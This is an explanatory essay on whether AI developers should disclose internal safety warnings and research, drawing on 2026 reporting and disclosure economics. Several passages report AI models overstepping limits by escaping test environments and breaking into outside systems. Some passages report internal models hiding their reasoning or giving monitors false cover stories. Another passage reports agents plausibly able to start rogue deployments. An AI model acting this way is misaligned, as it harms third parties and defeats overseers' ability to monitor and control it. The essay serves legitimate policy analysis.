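# Should AI developers publish their internal research communications and safety warnings?

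## What are internal research communications, and who sees them now?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their internal research communications are what their staff write to one another about these models and their risks. They include memos, e-mails, chat messages, notes on unpublished experiments, forecasts and, occasionally, written objections to decisions.

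Few internal research communications leave the company that produced them. Legislators, journalists and most outside scientists judge the risks of AI from documents that developers prepare for publication, and they have no routine way to compare those documents with what staff told each other. Some employees, campaigners and lawmakers want developers to disclose their internal communications, at least those that concern danger to the public. Developers object that these communications contain trade secrets and security details. Much of the argument is about which documents to disclose, in what form, and to whom.

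### Five kinds of document

Raw test results are probably the most plentiful kind of internal research communication. Staff test a model on many tasks and collect scores, logs and transcripts. For example, a spreadsheet might list a new model's results on two hundred hacking exercises and link to a record of every attempt. Outsiders usually get only a few figures from this material, which may not be enough to support firm conclusions. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites an independent analysis of the multiple-choice tests that OpenAI had published on biological risk for its model o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either.

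A risk assessment is a judgement about what the results mean, such as a ten-page paper concluding that a model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public account of how it meets its legal duties, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. A more elaborate form, the safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Another, the risk report, compiles the evidence on a developer's current level of risk, including the weaknesses of its safeguards.

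An internal warning is an employee's message telling colleagues or managers about a risk or a failing safeguard. The reply belongs with the warning because only the reply shows later readers how managers judged it. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

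Internal research communications include forecasts of what future models will be able to do. For example, a research lead might circulate a chart of the next three training runs, with a note that the second will probably produce a model that can find unknown software flaws without help. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that developers should make such forecasts and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. Some of this material becomes public. According to Transformer, Google said in 2025 that its Gemini models might reach a "critical capability level" for cybersecurity within months.

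An incident investigation looks back at something that went wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Under OpenAI's framework, response teams look for an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and may write a retrospective. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a public technical report on what the company had learned, which is separate from the investigators' file.

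Different kinds of communication often appear in the same document. One memo may quote test logs, assess them and object to a plan, so a company can have a good reason to withhold one page but not the next.

### How far one memo travels

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that her company's monitoring software covers the big training runs but skips many of the tests in which a new model can execute code and reach the internet. She writes a two-page memo that gives the number of unmonitored runs, includes a log excerpt that worries her, and asks the company to stop testing until it closes the gap.

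She chooses to show it to her team first. Her colleagues can add cases or correct her, for example if there is a second monitor she did not know about.

Normally the team's lead decides whether to forward the memo to management. Managers can pause the tests, pay for more monitoring, or tell the researcher it can wait. A researcher who expects the lead to dismiss the memo may have another route. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that OpenAI has a published policy on how employees can raise concerns. Management at OpenAI includes the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews formal reports on a model, including one about its safeguards, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the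 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice. The group might therefore see the researcher's point only as one line in a report that somebody else drafted, or not see it at all.

Management reports to the board. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, that oversees major releases and can delay one over safety concerns. Directors of any company rely heavily on executives for information, so management largely decides whether they see the full memo, a summary or nothing. Even if the memo reaches the committee, the researcher wants to stop a test, and OpenAI described only a power over releases.

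The first readers outside the company would be third-party evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety evidence. METR did this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the METR employee who ran the exercise describes the process. METR sent written questions to its contacts at each company, who passed their answers up the chain for lawyers and communications staff to review before the company sent an official response. The companies then had discretion over redaction, the removal of sensitive passages before others see a document. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk under study, so METR could not ask open-ended ones. A friend of the employee compared this to auditing a building's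 security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Evaluators would learn of our researcher's memo only if a question happened to call for it and the company chose to answer fully.

She could send it to an evaluator herself, at some risk to her job. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three deny mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI cites a "significant breach of trust" and says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident.

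The company's lawyers and compliance staff mostly decide what regulators see. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require quarterly summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The company writes these summaries, so it could describe the monitoring gap explicitly or include it in a general statement about safeguards. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but on an ordinary reading, an unmonitored test doesn't count as an incident unless something goes wrong during it.

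The public is the last to see the memo. Executives decide whether to release it, unless someone passes it to a newspaper. The researcher may also be able to make a protected disclosure, a report that her employer cannot legally punish her for making. Otherwise, she loses control of where her warning goes once it leaves her team.

### What the public reads instead

A developer usually publishes a system card with each new model, summarising the model's tests and safeguards. It also keeps a safety framework on its website, a standing statement of how it will assess and reduce severe risks. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the law require the largest developers to publish both, with redactions for material that could endanger the public or the model's security. At the time, the practice depended on developers' promises, and they did not always keep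 them. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

Research papers are the other public source, and companies choose what to release there too. *On closed door safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on multiple accounts that frontier developers keep some safety research to themselves. Its author is confident that this happens but much less sure why. One suggestion in the discussion is that methods for supervising advanced models also help make models more capable, so developers don't want to share them with rivals.

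These documents can be entirely true and still omit the quarrel behind them. Suppose the invented company later writes in its system card that it monitors frontier training runs for signs of harmful behaviour. That is correct, but the researcher's complaint was about the other runs, and a reader of the card has no reason to suspect that there are any. Summaries also tend to record outcomes. If five people wanted the tests stopped and an executive overruled them, readers of the card learn only that the tests took place and what the scores were.

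In an August 2026 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The statement did not mention that employees had complained of poor monitoring beforehand. The public learned of those complaints six weeks later from The New York Times.

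The disagreement may also be about what the evidence supports, even when no one disputes the facts. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk through the automation of research and development. METR reviewed that section along with additional non-public material and, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Outsiders know of this objection because METR published it. If an Anthropic employee had made the same objection in an email, it would have been an internal warning and would probably not have become public.

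### Risk before release

A system card comes out with a model, and by then the company may have been using the model for some time. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it commonly lasts weeks or months. They give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too.

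Documents published at a model's release come too late to warn of dangers that arise before customers can use it. METR lists three such dangers: someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) may pursue goals that nobody gave them, sabotaging research or copying themselves out of the company's computers. METR compares these risks to those of dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment.

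By 2026 there was evidence on the last of these. METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside the participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not to make it highly robust. In the Hugging Face incident that followed, the model was still being tested. Outside evaluators had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught a failure that arose so much earlier. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its published account of its safeguards, OpenAI now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

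The researcher's memo comes from this early period. It concerns a model that has no system card yet and may never get one if the company decides not to release it. Charnock and colleagues see a similar gap in reporting tied to releases, which may never cover internal uses that do not feed into a particular product. They propose that developers report at least every 90 days.

### Four separate questions

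People who ask whether developers should publish their internal communications may have any of four things in mind.

One option is to publish the memo itself, with its date, wording and log excerpt, perhaps with the author's name redacted. Outsiders then see what she wrote and how strongly she put it, along with anything else on the page.

When a company publishes the substance, it says in its own words that its monitoring missed a class of tests, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Readers learn that fact but don't see the log excerpt. They have to trust the company's account of how serious the gap was, and they may not learn who pointed it out or when.

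A company can also show the document to a trusted reviewer and publish nothing. Charnock and colleagues favour a mixture, with a high-level public report and the sensitive detail reserved for evaluators and regulators. Sometimes very few people have access. According to Planned Obsolescence, when METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, a single METR employee held the findings for three weeks and kept them even from his own manager. The company and the reviewer also negotiate what the reviewer may repeat. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a November 2026 agreement in which OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, work inside the company for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential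 information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly.

Contracts and employment law govern whether an employee may speak, and a company can let her speak without releasing any documents. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal company information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticize the company, even if the criticism reveals no secret. If the company released her from both, the researcher could tell a legislator that she had warned her managers and that they had continued testing, while keeping her memo private. A company could also publish the memo but forbid her to discuss it.

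## What have internal warnings and unpublished findings shown when they came out?

The two OpenAI employees who had complained to executives about poor monitoring spoke to The New York Times without the company's permission. The newspaper saw their e-mails and reported on them on 29 September 2026. Other warnings have come out through resignations, unnamed sources and a lawsuit, and companies have announced some of their failures themselves. The evidence ranges from sworn testimony about events several years old to statements of fear that nobody outside the companies can check.

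### Leaked e-mails

The employees sent their e-mails months before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. They say executives told them the tests had to stay on schedule, and the company then took no extra security measures. 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months. The newspaper also saw messages in which employees asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage everyday security had flaws. The two employees say the company either ignored such questions or acted too slowly.

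OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety reports seriously and has internal channels for making them. He said it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety practices faster. He does not dispute the e-mails in the comments 凤凰网 published.

Before the leak, anyone reading OpenAI's August statement about the gaps in its monitoring could reasonably assume that nobody had noticed them before the break-in. Outsiders learned a good deal from the leak about the decision to carry on without more monitoring, but little new about the monitoring itself.

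It is harder to say what would have happened if the executives had listened. The models' developers failed to detect the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), so better monitoring might have caught it early. But catching it early wouldn't necessarily have stopped it, and the reporting doesn't establish whether the employees had complained about the kind of test that went wrong. The executives may also have had reasons they never put in an e-mail.

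The newspaper also saw an exchange about a warning from outside the company. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron said they had told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to help find a way into its systems. OpenAI at first questioned their methods. In a shared channel on the messaging service Slack, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, deplored the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for reporting the flaw. One of them said the flaw could have given him full access to the Slack messages of OpenAI's staff, and so to much of the company's internal communications.

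### Unnamed sources and resignations

OpenAI staff had described similar pressure two years earlier. In the summer of 2023, the company promised the White House that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology. The next spring, according to the Sun Journal, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol so that the model GPT-4o could launch in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before the testing began. Three people gave this account anonymously because they feared retaliation.

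Others had warned that OpenAI's secrets were easy to steal. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people who said employees had taken such concerns to top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

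OpenAI disputes how much this exposed. It says that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A spokeswoman said the company invests heavily in security. OpenAI also seems to have changed course, though late. One source said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

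The employees had reason to worry. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where staff discussed it. Executives told employees about the breach, but the public didn't learn of it until more than a year later.

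Jacob Coxon, by contrast, made a general accusation, without releasing documents or describing a particular failure. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning because neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first".

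According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Two of his former colleagues backed parts of this under their own names. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. A second team leader, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

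Neither Hubinger nor Coxon endorsed the charge of irresponsibility. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake.

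Fears about advanced AI were already public within the field. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had also signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The more surprising news was that the head of alignment science at a leading developer said plainly that his employer had no plan for the problem he works on.

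Sceptics suspect that talk of extinction is meant to raise valuations and invite regulation that protects the largest companies. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. But even a sincere account of private conversations is hard to check, and Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Messages or internal forecasts might settle whether leaders are gloomier in private than in public, but nobody has released any.

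*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. Within a week, though, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly and committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators internal access to its systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised the same day to match the commitment.

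Two months after Coxon warned about the direction of the industry, more than two dozen insiders spoke to Axios about models that already existed. They said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

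Developers often have a model write out its reasoning step by step so that a monitor can check it for signs of rule-breaking. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models have at times hidden their reasoning entirely or produced a false "cover story" for the monitors. Some sources thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

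OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

Outsiders already knew that such models existed, because the companies had shown off their results. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The sources also claimed that these models are hard to control, and the public had far less evidence about that than about their mathematical ability. There were more than two dozen sources, too many to dismiss easily as a few malcontents. Still, they may have described different models, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Logs from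 the tests would be better evidence than another dozen interviews.

### What a lawsuit put on the record

A court can make a company hand over documents and its leaders answer questions under oath. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued it in February 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned the non-profit mission he had paid for. Shortly before the trial in April 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. According to the news site Sources, they included partial depositions of Altman, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two former board members.

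Much of this was about money and personalities. Less of it concerned safety, and the clearest example was a test in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks), testified at the trial. According to NeuronFeed, she said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it.

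Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, had already told journalists about the Indian test in 2024. In the account that the NZ Herald carried, he said it took place in 2022 and cited it as an example of safety procedures that rarely seemed to slow anything down. At the trial, a second witness described the test under oath. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, it was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's non-profit board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. The public therefore first heard of the test about two years after it happened, and the court testimony came about two years later.

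Board members, who were supposed to receive other people's internal warnings, had also objected to how OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

There is weaker support for the claim by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that Altman released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. The Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to an expert on non-profit governance, who had to assume it was true to say what a board should do about it, so the expert's answer is not evidence that it happened.

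The trial also let OpenAI's lawyers question the witnesses, something newspaper sources seldom face. Under questioning, Campbell conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about what the founders owed Musk and their mission, so the verdict does little to settle whether OpenAI handled any particular warning well.

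Lawyers look for documents that help them win, so a safety memo comes out in litigation only if it bears on the case. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Sutskever confirming in October 2025 that he had put two screenshots in a memo. Musk's side wanted that memo as evidence about OpenAI's leadership. An equally serious message about a faulty biological test, for example, might have stayed in the files because neither side had any use for it.

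### Research that stayed inside

Withheld research is harder to find than withheld warnings because unpublished papers leave few traces. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who say their company discouraged them from publishing. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

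Two months later Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left the company. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person at OpenAI to have problems over research they wanted to publish. Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Outsiders can read Toner's published paper and judge whether the rebuke was fair, which they cannot do when an author abandons a draft after a discouraging meeting.

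These accounts show friction at one company but reveal little about what the unpublished work contained. A communications department might hold back a damaging finding, or it might object to a weak paper with an alarming title. The researcher would complain in either case, and outsiders would need the drafts and the reviewers' comments to tell which had happened.

### What the companies announced themselves

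OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed some of the most alarming events of 2026. That summer, about a week apart, they announced that their models had escaped from test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations. According to Huamani, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

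More announcements followed in September. The day after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Google reported its own incidents, and OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites, as Lau and colleagues recount. OpenAI also said that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and it found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

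Such admissions deserve a good deal of trust about the events they describe. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and neither had an obvious reason to invent a break-in at a government website. The admissions are less reliable as complete accounts, because the company decides what to include. In late September, a group of engineers and researchers published an independent report with new details of the Hugging Face incident. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents had tried to send messages to Anthropic's Claude and had used other AI models to get past websites' defences against bots.

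Companies may also have limited choice about some of these disclosures. If a model breaks into another firm's servers, the victim can find the traces and publish them, so the developer does better to disclose the break-in first. If a model quietly sabotages an experiment or misleads a monitor inside the company, there is no outside victim to expose it. Voluntary announcements therefore probably cover break-ins much better than internal failures, and they can't cover anything the company hasn't detected.

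凤凰网 relays that OpenAI had more known cases of troubling behaviour by its models than any other developer, including about a dozen in which they broke into organisations or tried to. Kokotajlo blamed very poor safety measures and careless training, though he said other AI companies were not much better. The count fits his explanation, but OpenAI would also appear more dangerous if it had searched harder for incidents, announced more of them, or attracted more attention from reporters.

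### Warnings that never surface

The leaked warnings are a skewed sample of internal warnings. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to call a reporter, and a reporter has little reason to write about a warning that the company acted on. The OpenAI e-mails became news because the company's models later attacked somebody. Without the July attack, the two employees might have looked overcautious, and probably nobody outside the company would have heard of them.

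Suppose staff at one company send 200 warnings in a year. Managers act on 180, another 15 turn out to be mistaken, and two of the remaining five reach a newspaper. At another company, staff send ten warnings, managers ignore all ten, and two reach a newspaper. Outsiders see the same two stories about each company, even though the first handles warnings fairly well and the second is dangerous.

A few warnings that led to changes have become public. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra followed safety concerns from researchers, and the public learned of it because the company had to explain why the product was missing. A company doesn't have to explain publicly a warning that only leads it to delay a test by a week or add a monitor. Mistaken warnings become public even less often, since few people leak an e-mail to show that their own warning was wrong.

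The sample is also heavily weighted towards OpenAI, which has had a major lawsuit, several former employees willing to talk and years of close press attention. Very little comparable material has emerged from Google or Meta. Their staff may have less to complain about, or they may be more loyal or more afraid. Fear can reduce leaks from OpenAI too. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers it fired, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. One of the three was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If leaks from the company stop, outsiders will not be able to tell whether managers have started listening to staff or staff have become too afraid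 to speak.

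## How does withholding documents change what outsiders can conclude about AI risk?

Outsiders can learn something from a company's silence only if they would probably have seen a warning had someone written one.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 AI developers have a serious safety problem. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company should put the chance of a problem at 10%. Staff write a warning memo at 80% of the companies that have a problem and, because people sometimes worry without good cause, at 20% of the companies that don't. That makes 80 sound memos and 180 mistaken ones.

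Suppose companies publish every memo. An outsider who sees one knows that the company is among 260 with memos, of which 80 have a problem:

P(problem | memo) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

If there is no memo, the company is one of the other 740, and 20 of those have a problem. The chance that the company has a problem falls to 20/740, or about 2.7%.

If companies instead keep their memos secret and one in ten leaks, whether sound or mistaken, 8 sound memos and 18 mistaken ones get out. The chance that a company with a leaked memo has a problem is still 31% (8/26), but 92 of the other 974 companies also have one. An outsider who hears nothing about a company should put its chance of having a problem at about 9.4% (92/974), barely below the 10% rate for all companies.

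Secrecy makes it harder for this outsider to tell which companies have problems, though her estimates are still right on average if she knows how often memos leak. With full publication, a regulator who inspects every company with more than a 20% chance of a problem would inspect 260 companies and find 80 of the 100 problems. With leaks alone, the regulator would inspect 26 companies and find eight problems. However, 180 of the 260 inspections under full publication would find nothing.

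Outsiders misjudge the risk when they misjudge how often serious warnings leak. If no warning has come out of a company, someone who assumes such warnings always leak will estimate a 2.7% chance of a problem there, less than a third of the true figure.

Mistaken memos may also be more likely to leak than sound ones. If managers usually act on sound warnings and reject mistaken ones, the frustrated employees who call reporters will mostly be mistaken. Suppose 5% of 80 sound memos leak, and 20% of 180 mistaken ones. Outsiders then see four sound memos and 36 mistaken ones, so a leaked memo implies a 10% chance of a problem, the same as their estimate before the leak. The chance is also 10% if nothing leaks. The leaks are worthless as evidence, even though every leaked memo is genuine and alarming. This is because staff are four times as likely to write a memo where there is a problem, but mistaken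 memos are four times as likely to leak. If mistaken memos leaked even more readily, a leak should make outsiders slightly less worried.

The bias could run the other way if employees leak memos mainly when managers ignore a danger that the employees can demonstrate. If 20% of sound memos leak and 5% of mistaken ones do, there is a 64% chance that the problem described in a leaked memo is real.

| How memos get out | Chance of a problem if outsiders see a memo | Chance of a problem if they see nothing |
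|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all of them | 31% | 2.7% |
| One in ten leaks at random | 31% | 9.4% |
| 5% of sound and 20% of mistaken memos leak | 10% | 10% |
| 20% of sound and 5% of mistaken memos leak | 64% | 8.6% |

Outsiders don't know which row they are in. Readers of the leaked OpenAI e-mails can't see how many similar e-mails stayed inside the company or how many of those were mistaken. The example also assumes that staff would write the same memos whether or not the company published them, which is doubtful.

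### When silence gives a company away

The example leaves out companies' incentives to publish. A real company with good news has a reason to publish it, and two economists showed in 1981 that this can push companies with bad news to publish too.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He can tell them as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because they can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because if he had seven he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the true number.

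Economists call this result unravelling. When there are many sellers, the one with the fullest box discloses its contents first. The average amount in the silent sellers' boxes then drops a little, which gives the seller with the next fullest box a reason to disclose, and so on down to the seller with an empty box.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal any of the data he holds about his product but can't misreport it. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable. The salesman conceals something only if buyers will then think at least as well of the product as they would if they knew everything, so concealment never leaves their opinion too low. But buyers who understand this are right on average, so their opinion can't ever be too high either, and the salesman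 gains nothing by concealing data.

Suppose every AI developer ran the same test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, everyone knew this, and anyone could verify any published result. The developer with the safest model would publish first, and the others would have to follow. A law compelling disclosure would then add nothing to a law against lying.

### Why developers can often stay silent

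In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's, they can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", which he admits is an extreme assumption. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change the share price but not future earnings, such as a forecast of annual profits. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information to disclose.

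Another invented example shows how this stops the unravelling. Each of 100 companies has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Seventy-five of them have run a test and know their score. The other 25 haven't run one and can't prove it. Every company wants to look as safe as possible to outsiders.

The 50 companies that score above 33 publish their results. The 25 that score below 33 stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart from the 25 that never ran the test. The hidden scores average about 17 and the untested companies would average 50, so outsiders should expect a silent company to score about 33. A company with a score of 30 therefore looks slightly better if it says nothing.

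The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a company may also stay silent because publishing would harm it, even when everyone knows it has the information. Suppose all 100 companies have run the test, and publishing harms a company as much as losing ten points would. Companies that score below 20 now keep quiet, because outsiders assume that a silent company scores about 10, and publishing a score of 20 would also leave a company with the equivalent of 10. Outsiders are right to read silence as bad news here, but they can't tell a company that scores 19 from one that scores 1.

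Grossman's conditions fit some of AI developers' documents much better than others. Everyone expects a frontier developer to test a major new model, so people notice when the results are missing, as they did when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders don't know when to expect an internal warning, so they don't notice when one is withheld. The theory therefore predicts that developers will publish system cards fairly often and internal warnings hardly ever, which is roughly what happens. A developer whose staff had raised no objections might want to say so, but couldn't prove it without opening all its files.

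Some claims are also much easier to check than others. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class rank, which a patient can look up, with the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A score on a public benchmark is like the class rank, because outsiders can rerun the test once the model is available. OpenAI's statement that it takes all safety reports seriously is more like the boast, because it is harder for outsiders to check.

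Nobody could read all the evidence even if developers published it. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data, and found that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A system card that gives thirty figures from thousands of test runs could be selective in the same way. Milgrom's buyer protects himself by assuming that everything left out is no better than the worst figure he has seen. But unlike most readers of system cards, he knows how many pieces of data there are.

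Grossman's seller discloses how full the box is because buyers pay more for a fuller one, but an AI developer's customers may not pay more for a lower risk of catastrophe. Commenting on the LessWrong post *On closed-door AI safety research*, one reader wrote that as a customer he wouldn't care how likely his supplier was to cause a catastrophe, because the harm would fall on everybody, whichever company they bought from. If many customers think like him, a developer can keep quiet about catastrophic risk without losing many sales.

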